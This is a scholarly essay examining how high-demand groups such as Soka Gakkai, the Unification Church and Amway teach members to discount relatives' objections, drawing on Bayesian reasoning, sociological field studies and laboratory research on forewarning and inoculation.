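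Unlike Jones, the member's sister is someone the member has known since childhood. The member can remember whether she was right about the last job and the last boyfriend. The teacher has probably never met her. He may well know more than she does about an ancient scripture, but she is better placed to notice that the member has stopped sleeping. The member's good reasons for trusting him about the scripture aren't reasons to trust his opinion of the member's family.

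Begby is right that trusting someone's claim usually involves trusting that person's judgement of the evidence, at least on subjects the person knows, and that an objection has less effect when it is already expected. But to dismiss her sister's objection rationally, the member still needs either well-supported information about her sister or much better reason to trust the teacher than her sister on the point in dispute. A group's warning is therefore easiest to defend when it concerns strangers and hardest to defend when it concerns close relatives, who are the outsiders most likely to hold a member back.

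Begby allows that the warning can come after the criticism. Telling someone who has just heard a surprising criticism, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" can work in the same way if the listener already knows something about the critic that would make the criticism unsurprising. This matters for an AI interpreter because people will usually show it a message they have already read. Its explanation can be tested in the same way, by asking whether it adds any well-supported information about the sender or only gives the reader a reason to stop listening.

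### When an objection counts in the group's favour

A prophecy can even make an objection count in the group's favour. Suppose the member believes that sound groups almost always provoke opposition, so that her sister would object to a sound group with probability 0.95 and to an unsound one with probability 0.8. Of the 1,000 members, 665 in sound groups and 240 in unsound groups would then hear an objection, so hearing one should raise her confidence that her group is sound from 70% to 73.5%.

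But her sister's silence would also be evidence. Only 35 members in sound groups hear no objection, compared with 60 in unsound groups. If her sister says nothing, she should lower her confidence that the group is sound to 37%.

| What the member believes | Chance of objection if sound | Chance of objection if unsound | Confidence after objection | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
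| No warning | 0.30 | 0.80 | 47% | 89% |
| Sisters object either way | 0.80 | 0.80 | 70% | 70% |
| Sound groups provoke opposition | 0.95 | 0.80 | 73.5% | 37% |

The possible gains and losses in each row balance. A member who believes the prophecy has a 90.5% chance of gaining 3.5 percentage points and a 9.5% chance of losing 33, so she should expect her confidence to stay at 70% on average. This is true of any consistent reasoner. If she expected the call to make her more confident whatever her sister did, she would already have a reason to be more confident now.

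If opposition is evidence for a teaching, its absence must be evidence against it. Nichiren seems to have accepted this when he wrote that without devils there would be no way of knowing that the teaching was correct. Modern Soka Gakkai literature is harder to reconcile with this principle, because it counts both a family's opposition and its eventual softening in the practice's favour. A member may be right to count either one. But she can treat both her father's anger and his later kindness as evidence that the practice works only if she can name some other outcome, perhaps his lasting indifference, that would make her doubt it.

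A member could easily break this rule without noticing. When she hears an objection, she may remember the prophecy at once. But if her family goes six months without mentioning the group at dinner, there is no particular evening when she is likely to think that her confidence should have fallen. If she counts only the objections, her confidence can keep rising even if the prophecy is worthless.

She should also ask what justifies the gap between 0.95 and 0.8. A fulfilled prophecy supports a group only if it would have been less likely to come true for an unsound group. Families object to groups that exploit their members, often for good reasons, and the leaders of such groups can foresee this as easily as anyone. If the member therefore raises her estimate for unsound groups from 0.8 to 0.9, her sister's objection raises her confidence in the group only to 71%. If families object to sound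 and unsound groups equally often, a correct prophecy that they will object is no evidence of which kind she has joined.

Nguyen calls the more general pattern a "disagreement-reinforcement mechanism", in which members' beliefs make contrary opinions count as support for what they already think. In Nguyen's example, a cult leader teaches that everyone outside the group is controlled by alien ghosts from Mars. The leader says the ghosts hate the group for knowing about them, so outsiders will deny that the ghosts exist and call the members lunatics. When outsiders do this, the members hear only what they expected. The leader's prediction has also come true, which Nguyen thinks gives them some reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber does not require such a mechanism, but every plausible real example Nguyen has come across includes some version of it.

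The leader's correct prediction gives the members little reason to trust him more. It shows that he knows how people react to being told about alien ghosts, which anyone could have guessed. They would have more reason to trust him if he had predicted something that only a person who was right about the ghosts was likely to know.

Nguyen also notes that conspiracy theories let people treat independent critics as a single source. This can matter more than discounting any one of them. Suppose the member's sister, her doctor and an old friend all object, without having spoken to one another, and the likelihood ratio is 0.375 each time. Her confidence should fall from 70% to 47%, then to 25%, then to 11%. If she believes that one devil is speaking through all three, she may count them as one objection and stop at 47%, even if she gives that objection its full weight. Sometimes she would be right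 to count them as one, for example if her sister had phoned the other two first, because their objections would then not be independent.

The same rule applies inside the group. Nguyen imagines followers who repeat whatever their guru, Jane, tells them without further thought. Their agreement should add no weight to her word, just as a second copy of a newspaper doesn't confirm the first. A member who counts forty such followers as forty independent sources, but three independent outsiders as one source, overestimates the support for the group and underestimates the outsiders' criticism.

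Disagreement can also raise a person's confidence without any prophecy. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby 2022) describes a believer who regards people as "anti-peers", more likely than chance to be wrong, because they disagree with her so systematically. If they take the other side on a new question, she has some reason, perhaps a slight one, to think she is right. A member might see her sister this way if her sister really had been wrong about nearly everything. But Begby's believer picks out her anti-peers partly by what she already believes. If the evidence of the sister's bad judgement is mostly that she dislikes the group, the member is using her faith in the group to discredit her sister, then treating her sister's disagreement as support for that faith.

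### Beliefs that predict their own counterevidence

Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, describe epistemic black holes as belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection. Someone who believes in such agents should expect evidence for them to be missing, and should not be surprised to find evidence against them. Conspiracy theories are the most obvious examples, but Boudry (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, says that epistemic black holes also occur in psychology and religion. Nichiren's devil king, who works through parents, seems to be such an agent. A teacher who says only that families get frightened has not described an epistemic black hole, because frightened relatives are not trying to hide anything.

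Defenders of an ordinary theory often have to invent an excuse for evidence against it, and critics can object that they made it up for that purpose. Boudry (2022) points out in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* that this objection doesn't work against a conspiracy theorist, because clever people plotting in secret would be expected to hide documents and plant false ones. Likewise, a believer who thinks a devil is trying to end her practice doesn't need a special excuse when her mother begs her to stop, because the doctrine already led her to expect such pleas.

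A drawback of this protection is that rival beliefs can have it too. Boudry and Hofhuis argue that epistemic black holes are arbitrary and tend to multiply, since anyone can keep the hidden agent and change whom it works for. A member who thinks a devil is using her sister to draw her away from the truth could suppose instead that it is using her teacher to keep her from the truth, and the same evidence would fit. Soka Gakkai's American newspaper says that devilish functions can work through people one respects, which for most members would include their teachers. She would need some other reason to choose between the two beliefs, such as whether her sister or her teacher has been honest with her about money.

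In a formal study of a related problem, *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) argue that people can become unable to learn from what others say when their background beliefs and their interpretations depend on each other. They call this interpretive blindness and derive it from Bayesian reasoning and assumptions they consider mild. A member who reads her sister's message as an attack because of the doctrine, and then takes the attack as support for the doctrine, would be in such a loop.

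A belief can be true and open to evidence even if its holders expect to meet evidence against it. Boudry and Napolitano (2021, *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*) both quote the philosopher Brian Keeley, who argues that if somebody really is producing misleading evidence, it is reasonable to expect to find some. Boudry agrees that people can reject a suspected conspiracy too soon, and notes that some dismissed the Watergate scandal as a conspiracy theory before investigators established the facts. Soka Gakkai's founders would have been right to suspect that the wartime authorities who jailed them might also lie about them.

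Napolitano's reply is more useful here because it sets out what complete immunity would require. A piece of evidence makes no difference to a rational person's belief only if she is already certain, which nobody could reasonably be about a secret plot, or if the evidence is equally likely whether the belief is true or false. A believer can make that second condition hold for every possible piece of evidence only by keeping her belief extremely vague. For example, someone who thinks that unnamed people were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and are hiding the truth can explain away almost anything. If she believes instead that government officials had explosives planted in the towers' steel beams, investigators can look into the claim, and she should become less confident if they find too little explosive residue.

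Most members of high-demand groups also hold specific beliefs. They may expect the practice to improve their health, or the leaders to spend donations as they say they do. In Napolitano's example, a person believes that acupuncture can cure most common diseases and that drug companies are hiding the evidence, but he can still notice that acupuncture didn't cure his flu.

This limits what even a very good warning can do. The member in the worked example has accepted that her sister would object whether or not the group was sound, but she has accepted nothing about what her sister might say. Suppose her sister produces a bank statement showing that the group's treasurer pays his own rent out of donations. The member thinks the chance of seeing this is 0.02 if the group is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. Her confidence that the group is sound should then fall from 70% to 19%. Her teacher's remark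 that families get frightened doesn't change this, because her sister's fear wouldn't explain the bank statement.

She could decide that the statement is a forgery, but then she has to be right about the forger as well as the group. If she explains away her doctor and the group's former accountant in the same way, she needs a larger plot each time. Boudry argues that this is how conspiracy theories usually go wrong. A bigger plot should leave more traces, so the continued lack of traces requires an even bigger plot. Missing evidence means little in the first week of an investigation, but much more after years of diligent searching in a country with a free press.

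It is harder to disprove that a devil is behind the criticism than that a ring of forgers is. A devil needs no accomplices and leaves no paperwork, and one devil can account for any number of critics. But Napolitano observes that a theory about all-powerful conspirators makes no real predictions, because they could have produced any evidence we find. So if the devil can make a loving mother say anything, nothing she says is evidence that he exists.

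Napolitano concludes that complete resistance to evidence depends on how a person holds a belief, which can differ greatly between two people who believe the same thing. Two members of a congregation may both accept everything it teaches about obstacles, and one may still be shaken when her father tells her that she has changed, while the other is not.

### Reasonable responses and actual ones

The arguments so far concern what a person ought to believe after hearing a warning, and they can't show how members actually respond. Butzer suggests that people who fall for evidential preemption often trusted the speaker already. O'Reilly's viewers, for example, may have dismissed Obama's explanation because they thought O'Reilly was an excellent source. In that case, they would have dismissed it without the warning too. If a host they trusted even more had sided with Obama, the warning would probably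 have had no effect. Butzer also allows that predicting the other side's arguments can make a speaker seem like an expert, so the warning itself can create some of the trust.

These explanations are difficult to separate by watching a group. A member who trusts her teacher completely will probably both remember the warning and ignore her sister, whether or not one causes the other. To find out what the warning contributes, someone would have to compare people who trust a speaker equally and have heard the same claim, some with a warning and some without. Begby makes a similar point about belief polarisation, in which people grow more entrenched after exchanging views with others. Even if sound reasoning could produce it, in a particular case it "may be hopeless to determine" the cause without further information.

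Members may also respond in ways that have little to do with probability. One might resent a teacher for insulting her sister and ring her sister more often. Another might agree that her sister's objection proves nothing but be unable to bear hearing her cry. The married student left the early Unification Church group while still thinking its message was probably true.

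## Field studies of members who kept their outside ties

In the mid-1970s, Soka Gakkai's American branch, then called Nichiren Shoshu of America, claimed more than 200,000 adherents. Members lived in their own homes and worked ordinary jobs, and the movement didn't ask them to give up their families. That makes it a good place to study whether people can stay close to critics and still discount them. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, used the movement to test Lofland and Stark's seven conditions for conversion, one of which is that a convert's ties outside the group must be absent or neutralized.

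Snow joined a local group as a nominal convert and spent a year and a half attending meetings about three nights a week, taking phone calls from members at all hours, going on recruiting trips and giving a testimony when called on. Only some members knew that Snow was a sociologist. The study also draws on interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies published in the movement's newspaper, the *World Tribune*, between 1966 and 1974. The members who gave them had belonged for 20 months on average.

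### Relatives, roommates and karma

Snow and Phillips found little support for the condition about outside ties. They concluded that joining might even strengthen a convert's relationships with family, co-workers and classmates, for two reasons. Members learned that their present troubles resulted largely from their own past actions, so they tried to change themselves and stopped blaming other people. They also saw every outsider as a possible convert. One member compared outsiders to freshly sown seeds that would blossom if tended. The movement constantly reminded members to look after their relationships with outsiders.

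The evidence for stronger ties is more limited than the conclusion suggests. Snow and Phillips quote a woman who decided that her quarrels with her roommate were her own fault, and a man who stopped blaming his parents, his school and his country. They don't count how many relationships improved and how many got worse. Testimonies are also a poor source for such a count, because they typically describe a problem and then the benefit of chanting. Nearly half of the 504 members mentioned earlier trouble with a spouse, child, parent or someone else, so a happier family is a benefit we would expect to find in their testimonies. The newspaper was also used partly for recruiting, so its editors had little reason to print the story of a member whose husband had moved out.

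Snow and Phillips also point to how people joined. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 270 (82%) described recruitment by a friend or relative, and 60 by a stranger. This shows that the movement spread mostly through existing relationships. But these friends and relatives were themselves members. A woman whose brother brings her to a meeting keeps her brother, and there are no objections from him to explain. The figure doesn't cover friends and relatives outside the movement, who may have disapproved.

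Members who lived at home still had little time for outsiders. Core members spent all their leisure time on the movement's activities, so a member could be on better terms with her parents and still see much less of them. Each newcomer had a Junior Group Leader, usually the person who had recruited them, who answered questions, coaxed them to meetings and visited them at home to help them chant correctly. Members often heard that a newcomer who lost touch with this leader was likely to fall away. Rudy and Greil would call this social encapsulation, and it did not require communal living.

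Snow and Phillips do not report how members explained the objections of relatives who disliked the movement. Their closest example is the woman with the roommate. She said that their failure to get along "wasn't her fault, but my fault", and that the things she had criticised in her roommate were faults of her own. She said that chanting and changing her character repaired the relationship.

If the roommate had complained that the woman was out at meetings every night, the woman could have treated the complaint in the same way, as a sign of something in herself that needed more chanting. She would probably have been pleasant about it, and the roommate might have felt heard. But more chanting would not have addressed the complaint, which was about the meetings. Self-blame is better for the friendship than a label such as "suppressive person" because it doesn't attack the critic's character,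 but it can dismiss a criticism just as completely. Jane Hurst, who studied the same movement over a longer period, found something similar within it. Members who disliked a feature of the organisation were advised to chant to change it.

This is a guess about how members might have reasoned, and many may never have needed to reason this way. Snow and Phillips suggest that outside ties mattered less here than in the early Unification Church partly because Nichiren Shoshu was not communal and had worked hard to appear respectable. They note that other researchers, studying a fundamentalist Christian sect, met parents who approved of their children's membership. Converts whose parents are pleased, or merely puzzled, can keep seeing them without having to explain why parents object. The study therefore shows that people can convert without losing their families, but it doesn't show that they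 can do so while their families argue against it.

Snow's later book on the same fieldwork lists free time, prior ties to members and a lack of strong competing commitments among the main factors in who joined. So people with a demanding family or career may seldom have become involved enough to need an explanation of their relatives' doubts.

### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy compared ten groups and found that in four of them, including Nichiren Shoshu, conversion did not depend on outside ties being absent or neutralized.

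| Group | Stigmatized by the public | Outside ties absent or neutralized | Bonds with members | Intensive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hare Krishna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divine Light Mission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christ Communal Organization (Jesus People) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A UFO group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Church of the Sun (occult) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
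| Nichiren Shoshu | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crusade House (fundamentalist Christian) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Levites (breakaway Mormons) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mormons | No | No | No | No evidence |

All five stigmatized groups had converts whose outside ties were absent or neutralized. Among the other five, only the Church of the Sun did, and its members had never had many close ties. Greil and Rudy offer two explanations. The stigmatized groups were also the ones in which joining meant a sharp break with old roles, and someone who gives up a job or a degree loses touch with the people they knew through it. Members of a group that most people consider strange may also need protection from friends and relatives who could talk them out of belonging.

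The first explanation is that converts drift away from outsiders as a side effect of moving house and changing how they live. The second is that the group has to deal with criticism. Ten cases can't separate these explanations, because the same five groups had both the bad reputation and the sharp break. Greil and Rudy also relied on other people's case studies, which defined and measured things differently.

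Divine Light Mission might have been useful evidence because only about a quarter of its members lived communally. The rest are the people in the comparison most likely to have lived among sceptics and discounted what they said. But the group's "yes" for outside ties could equally mean that these members had stopped seeing their old friends.

Greil and Rudy concluded that affectionate bonds with members and intensive interaction with them are the only indispensable conditions of the seven. However, the UFO group discouraged close ties among its followers, though it demanded a great deal of commitment, and the Mormon study had no evidence about interaction. Greil and Rudy also doubted that the Mormon recruits had really converted.

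If these studies are right, a group's activities with its members matter more than how it deals with outsiders. A member may brush off her sister's worries mainly because she will spend the next evening with a dozen friends who don't share them. Her teacher's warning about families may add to this, or it may only help her explain a choice she has already made because of those friendships.

Some members have not absorbed the teaching at all. Greil and Rudy cite a study suggesting that people can commit to Hare Krishna long before they understand or accept its ideas. They also cite the sociologist Robert Balch, who found that active followers in the UFO group had persistent doubts about its leaders' teachings. A relative who met one of these followers might have heard a confident answer to every objection and left discouraged, while the follower privately wondered whether the relative was right.

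### How much protection an unusual belief needs

In a 1982 article on the "presumed fragility" of unconventional beliefs, Snow and the sociologist Richard Machalek disputed the assumption that such beliefs are easily broken. The idea that members of strange groups need protection from critics depends on that assumption. They returned to the subject in *Second thoughts on the presumed fragility of unconventional beliefs* (1983). Many sociologists had supposed that a believer surrounded by unbelievers would be under constant strain and would need fellow believers to keep the belief plausible. Snow and Machalek thought this treated believers too much like scientists testing a theory, since most people don't routinely check their beliefs and may not notice evidence against them.

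This is a different process from pre-emptive reframing. A member who reframes her father's objection recognises it as a challenge and explains it. The believer Snow and Machalek describe may hear the same objection and never connect it with whether the teaching is true. If many members are like this, their beliefs will survive contact with critics whether or not anyone has warned them, and a researcher could easily misattribute that survival to the warning.

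*The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) draws its evidence from how converts talk and reason, mostly in a Buddhist movement transplanted to America. Converts come to explain most of what happens to them by a single scheme, such as karma. They also suspend "analogical reasoning", meaning they resist comparing their faith with anything else. A worried mother often relies on such comparisons. She may say that her daughter was just as excited about her last diet, or that a cousin talked this way about selling vitamins. A convert who thinks her faith is unlike anything else won't see why these comparisons are relevant.

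Snow and Machalek think this way of talking identifies converts better than their beliefs or the kind of organisation they belong to. A group whose members talk this way might therefore get much of the benefit of a doctrine about critics without having one. But because Snow and Machalek use the talk to identify converts, their account can't also show that talking this way keeps converts from changing their minds.

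Recent historical work suggests that unusual beliefs can be fragile. Dorothy Martin, the leader of a small group, predicted a great flood in 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that after the prediction failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts ended. This contradicts *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the book that made the group famous, which says the believers responded to the failure by holding their beliefs more firmly and seeking converts.

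Both findings could be right about different kinds of evidence. Everyone who expects a flood on a certain day notices when it doesn't come. Relatives seldom have evidence that plain. A father might say that his daughter seems different lately, and she could much more easily miss that remark or put it down to his mood.

### Selling to the people who doubt you

Amway distributors can hardly avoid outsiders, because they sell to them. Many also have another job when they start. In Germany, new distributors list everyone they know, from relatives and old classmates to their hairdresser and butcher, and learn how to phone them to arrange a presentation of the business. If Amway banned distributors from talking to sceptics, it would lose customers.

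Izak (2009), in *Spirituality in organization*, summarises an American study of Amway by the organisational researcher Michael Pratt. In Izak's account, Amway encloses its members in a mental fortress, where they can reinterpret anything that seems to contradict the company's outlook as support for it. Distributors who fail to make money can attribute this to God's will, and rebelling against a supervisor counts as "a work of a devil". If wealthy distributors keep working after they no longer need the income, others can see this as proof that the business serves a higher purpose.

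These examples are mostly about disappointment and disobedience within the business, so they show how distributors might interpret a relative's doubts but don't record anyone doing so. Pratt's own findings also suggest that the fortress was less effective than Izak's summary implies. According to Pratt, Amway first unsettles people's sense of who they are and then supplies a new one. Distributors identify with the company when both steps work, but if either fails, they may drift away from it, turn against it or remain torn. Pratt met people in all these conditions, so the same methods worked on some distributors and failed on others.

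Izak describes similar failures in a voluntary organisation with a spiritual master. Its branches could barely communicate with one another, and members took this as a spiritual lesson in looking after themselves. Some "mutineers" had heard this explanation but thought instead that a few people at the top had encouraged the confusion because they were making money from it.

Groß (2010), in *Spiritual Cleansing*, studied Amway distributors in Germany, where the company had about 85,000 of them. Groß attended 16 weekly meetings over six months and a rally of about 1,500 people in Austria, and interviewed 19 active members, six former members and an outside critic whose friends had joined. Active members called Amway the fairest opportunity there was, because anyone could join for about 40 euros and everyone earned commission by the same rules. Former members disagreed entirely, and one called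 the talk of fairness a "fairy tale hour".

The active distributors saw outsiders as people they could help. One high-ranking distributor told a weekly meeting, "People outside are waiting for our business." On this view, a friend who doesn't want to join hasn't yet accepted help. This resembles the Nichiren Shoshu member's idea of outsiders as seeds, and both views give a member a reason to stay friendly. But the distributor also earns commission on what her recruits sell, so a friend who feels used has noticed something true about the arrangement, which a distributor who thinks she is helping can easily miss.

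Some friendships ended anyway. One distributor said of earlier friends, "I've lost nothing with losing them", and added that deep down they had always wanted to be in another world. Groß doesn't record who ended these friendships or why. The friends may have tired of sales talk. The distributor was explaining a loss that had already happened, and by the time a member says such a thing, there may be no critics left to discount. Other active members told Groß that they preferred the company of fellow "Amwaynians", although nobody had forbidden them to see anyone else.

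Distributors also have a financial reason to sound certain. The people above them advise them not to voice doubts about the products, the commissions or the company, because the distributors' own recruits might become discouraged and stop selling. When a distributor assures her brother that everything is going well, he can't tell from her answer whether she has learned to discount his scepticism or agrees with him and fears for her income if she says so.

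Pratt and Rosa (2003), in *Transforming work-family conflict into commitment in network marketing organizations*, studied three network marketing companies and identified a way to deal with critics without discrediting them. The companies made workers feel like family and also brought workers' families into the business. A husband who complains that his wife is out selling every evening may complain less if he comes along. Fourteen of the 19 active distributors whom Groß interviewed were couples. Some of these husbands and wives may once have doubted the business, but a couple who work together don't need an explanation for why spouses doubt it.

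None of this kept most people in Amway for long. Groß cites earlier reports that most distributors leave within a year, and one study in Japan put turnover at 60% to 70%. Low earnings may be reason enough to leave, and they are harder for a recruit to explain away than her friends' doubts, which she can put down to negativity. Groß estimates that about one German distributor in 177 could reach the level that pays roughly 2,200 to 3,000 euros a month before costs.

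Amway's German handbook explains poor results by saying that people "do not function equally well all the time" but "a good system always works". A distributor who believes this will blame herself, as the woman with the roommate did. Some evidently do, because those who stay past the first year tend to remain even if they make little money. Others leave, and Groß's study doesn't show whether they leave because of the money, their friends or boredom.

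### Whether outside ties still draw people out

Studying people before they decide whether to join a group helps show whether outside ties have any pull. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did this in a study published in 1980, giving questionnaires to 104 guests at a series of Unification Church workshops. About 9% of them eventually joined. Greil and Rudy draw attention to the guests who seriously considered membership but decided against it. A crucial difference was that these guests had more affiliations outside the group than those who joined.

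This is better evidence than a convert's memories, because Galanter followed the guests through the process. It also fits the case of the married student who left the same movement for his wife. But the guests who joined also had a stronger need for affiliation than those who did not, and that need may have mattered more than how few outside friends they had. Galanter's comparison also doesn't show whether the outside friends said anything against the church, and they may have held guests back merely by expecting them home on Monday.

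In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the British sociologist Eileen Barker traced a much larger group, more than 1,000 people who had attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. As Greil and Rudy note, Barker also found differences in outlook and feeling between converts and guests who did not join, so outside ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

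These rates are a reason not to overstate how firmly such groups hold people. The Unification Church had a communal life, an elaborate theology and ready explanations for parental disapproval, but it still lost most of its guests within days and most of its recruits within a couple of years. Greil and Rudy attribute its trouble keeping members to the difficulty of maintaining a boundary between members and outsiders. If they are right, outsiders kept influencing people the church was trying to insulate.

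In *Leaving Cults* (1987), Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who were still members. A breakdown in members' insulation from the outside world was one of several things that could start them toward leaving. From the same interviews, Wright and Elizabeth Piper reported that members were more likely to leave if they had been close to their families and their parents disapproved of the group.

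This is some evidence against the idea that a family's opposition only confirms a member's faith. If it usually did, children of disapproving parents would be more likely to stay. Disapproval from a parent whom the member loves seems able to influence the member, even in groups that teach members to expect it.

A disapproving parent may also offer practical help, such as keeping a bedroom ready, paying for a course or lending the train fare. If a teacher persuades a member that his mother objects out of fear, her help is still available. When the member is tired or has quarrelled with the leader of his house, he may go home without having changed his mind about anything she said.

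Wright's comparison also depends on memory. People who have gone back to their parents have reason to remember the family as close, and people who are still in the group have reason to remember it as cold. All three groups also lived communally, so the results may not carry over to a member who sees her parents every Sunday. Regular contact could give her parents more influence over her, or it could give her practice at ignoring them.

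### The same group with and without the doctrine

Suppose that 1,000 people join a group and each has a sister who objects. Over two years, 900 leave, half of them because of what their sisters said. A researcher who then interviews the remaining 100 will meet only people whose sisters didn't persuade them to leave. Many will be able to explain why sisters object, and the researcher may conclude that this explanation is very effective, because the interviews leave out the 450 people on whom it failed.

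Snow and Phillips acknowledged that their testimonies came mainly from active, committed members. They argued that this sample suited their purpose, which was to see what converts had in common. It is less suited to studying pre-emptive reframing, because the most important cases are people who heard the doctrine, went home to a critical relative and left the group. Groß did interview former members, but only six, and they talked mainly about whether the company was fair.

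Interviewing more leavers would be of limited help, because they also tell their stories afterwards. Snow and Phillips describe converts who thought their lives were fine until they joined, then came to believe they had been miserable. One had thought himself "pretty cool" and later decided that he had been "a total loser". If someone can revise his memory of his own happiness this much, he can also revise his memory of what his mother said and why he ignored it. A member who now interprets his mother's objection as an obstacle may have thought at the time only that she was being tiresome.

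None of these studies compares members who had learned the doctrine about critics with members of the same group who had not. Comparing Greil and Rudy's ten groups can't isolate the doctrine's effect, because the groups also differ in theology, reputation and way of life. Researchers might get closer by following newcomers from their first meeting, recording when each one learned the doctrine, and asking them every month what their families had said and what they thought of it. But the newcomers who learned the doctrine early would probably be the most eager, and they might have ignored their families anyway.

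Randomly choosing which members learned the doctrine would solve that problem, but a religious movement is unlikely to agree to leave obstacles out of its teaching in half its districts for two years. Even if one did, members in those districts would still read about obstacles in the newspaper.

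## Laboratory experiments on forewarning and discrediting a speaker

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have warned randomly chosen volunteers about a persuasive message, left others unwarned, and compared how much each group changed its mind. Most of these researchers wanted to protect people from advertising, peer pressure or false news. The researchers used three kinds of warning, which are easily confused.

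### Warning, refuting and discrediting

Suppose a member's sister is going to say that the group takes too much of the member's money. The member's teacher could use forewarning, telling her only that her sister will try to talk her out of belonging. He could use inoculation, which deals with the argument itself, by telling her that her sister will bring up the money and explaining why the group needs it and how little it is. Or he could use source discrediting, telling her that her sister is jealous and shouldn't be trusted. Inoculation usually includes a forewarning as well. In *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization* (2018), Kurt Braddock lists its elements as an explicit warning that someone will try to persuade you and some tools for challenging what they say.

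The New Testament's prediction that a man's foes will be those of his own household is mainly a forewarning. The labels "suppressive person" and "dream stealer" discredit the source, as does the idea that Satan is using a relative, although that idea doesn't fault the relative's character. A teacher who says that families always object at first because they are frightened both forewarns of criticism and discredits the critics.

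Inoculation is harder to find in these teachings. One woman in the International Churches of Christ kept hearing that her marriage would have run into trouble even if she had never joined, which answers an argument her husband might well have made. But most of the doctrines don't address critics' arguments. This limits what we can learn from the experiments, because psychologists have studied inoculation far more than discrediting a speaker in advance.

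### McGuire's inoculation experiments

William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A person raised in a germ-free environment may look healthy but has no resistance, and McGuire thought that a belief nobody has ever challenged might be vulnerable in the same way. To test this, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) ran an experiment in two sessions:

1. They chose "cultural truisms", beliefs that their students had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal.
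2. In the first session, students read or wrote a defence of some of these beliefs. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief. A refutational defence mentioned arguments against it and answered them.
3. Two days later, the students read strong attacks on the beliefs.
4. They then rated how far they still agreed with each one. For comparison, the researchers also measured beliefs that they had attacked without a defence and beliefs that they had left alone.

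The attacks badly damaged the undefended beliefs. Refutational defences preserved much more of the original belief than supportive defences, which helped only a little. In a follow-up experiment, a refutational defence also protected against arguments it hadn't covered, so students were not just repeating memorised answers.

A new convert's belief is like a truism in that she has had little practice defending it. But she usually knows that most people don't share it, whereas McGuire's students had no idea anyone might argue against brushing their teeth.

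Later researchers extended the method to contested issues. Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.43 compared with no treatment, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect this size, the average inoculated person resists the message better than about two-thirds of people who were not inoculated. Protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but it declined after two weeks.

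Reminders can slow the decline. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments with texts, games and videos in which some participants received a "booster" after the original treatment. In the video experiment, a booster designed to help people remember the lesson preserved the full effect at 30 days. The boosters' advantage was not statistically significant in the text and game experiments. Memory of the inoculation predicted resistance better than the other factors the researchers examined. A group member who goes to several meetings a week is reminded of what she has learned far more often than any of these participants.

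### What a bare warning does

The main meta-analysis of forewarning without refutation is still *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which excluded inoculation studies. An earlier meta-analysis (Benoit, 1998) pooled 12 studies and found that warned people were less persuaded (r = 0.18, equivalent to a d of about 0.37). Wood and Quinn found almost the same effect in 17 studies. In the table, a negative number means the warning made people agree less with the message.

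| Comparison | Studies | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Warned or not, after hearing the message | 17 | −0.38 |
| The same, when the issue would soon affect the listener | 6 | −0.92 |
| The same, when it would not | 6 | −0.01 |
| The same, when a task distracted listeners after the warning | 3 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Warned and heard the message, against neither | 7 | 0.21 |
| Warned or not, before hearing the message | 20 | 0.37 |

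A warning therefore reduces a message's influence but does not eliminate it. People who were warned and then heard the message still agreed with it more than people who received neither the warning nor the message. If this holds for families, a group member who has been told to expect her sister's objection may still be swayed by it, but less than she would have been without the warning.

Wood and Quinn think warnings work because people who expect a challenge to an opinion they care about start thinking of reasons why they are right. Participants who had to list their thoughts between the warning and the message showed strong resistance, while those who had to do puzzles showed none. It made no difference whether the warning said what the speaker would argue or only that he meant to persuade. So after a teacher's passing remark that her parents will criticize the group, a member may think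 of most of the counterarguments herself on the way to their house. The remark may have little effect if she spends the journey answering emails.

The figure of −0.92 for issues that affect the listener is alarming, because few things affect a member more than whether her group is harming her. But the six experiments behind it had only 108 warned participants in total, and their results ranged from −0.17 to −2.70. The two largest effects came from one research team, which warned 10 people in one experiment and 20 in the other. Most of the "involving" issues were university policies, such as a compulsory final exam that would begin either soon or years later. Warnings probably matter more when people care about the issue, but these studies can't show how much more they would matter to someone deciding how to live.

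A warning can instead move people toward the speaker's position before the message arrives. People who expected to hear an expert shifted in this way (d = 0.71), apparently to avoid feeling gullible when they were persuaded. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message. People who expected to hear a peer did not shift, so a teacher who warns a member about her sister probably runs little risk of moving her toward her sister's view.

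### Discrediting only the speaker

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They knew of no earlier study that had tested discrediting a source in advance. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT had written the one-sided article, and most of its readers were told so. Before reading it, some of them saw a 174-word passage that didn't mention economics but explained that AI systems reproduce human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate.

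The passage lowered people's trust in information from AI, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who hadn't seen the passage.

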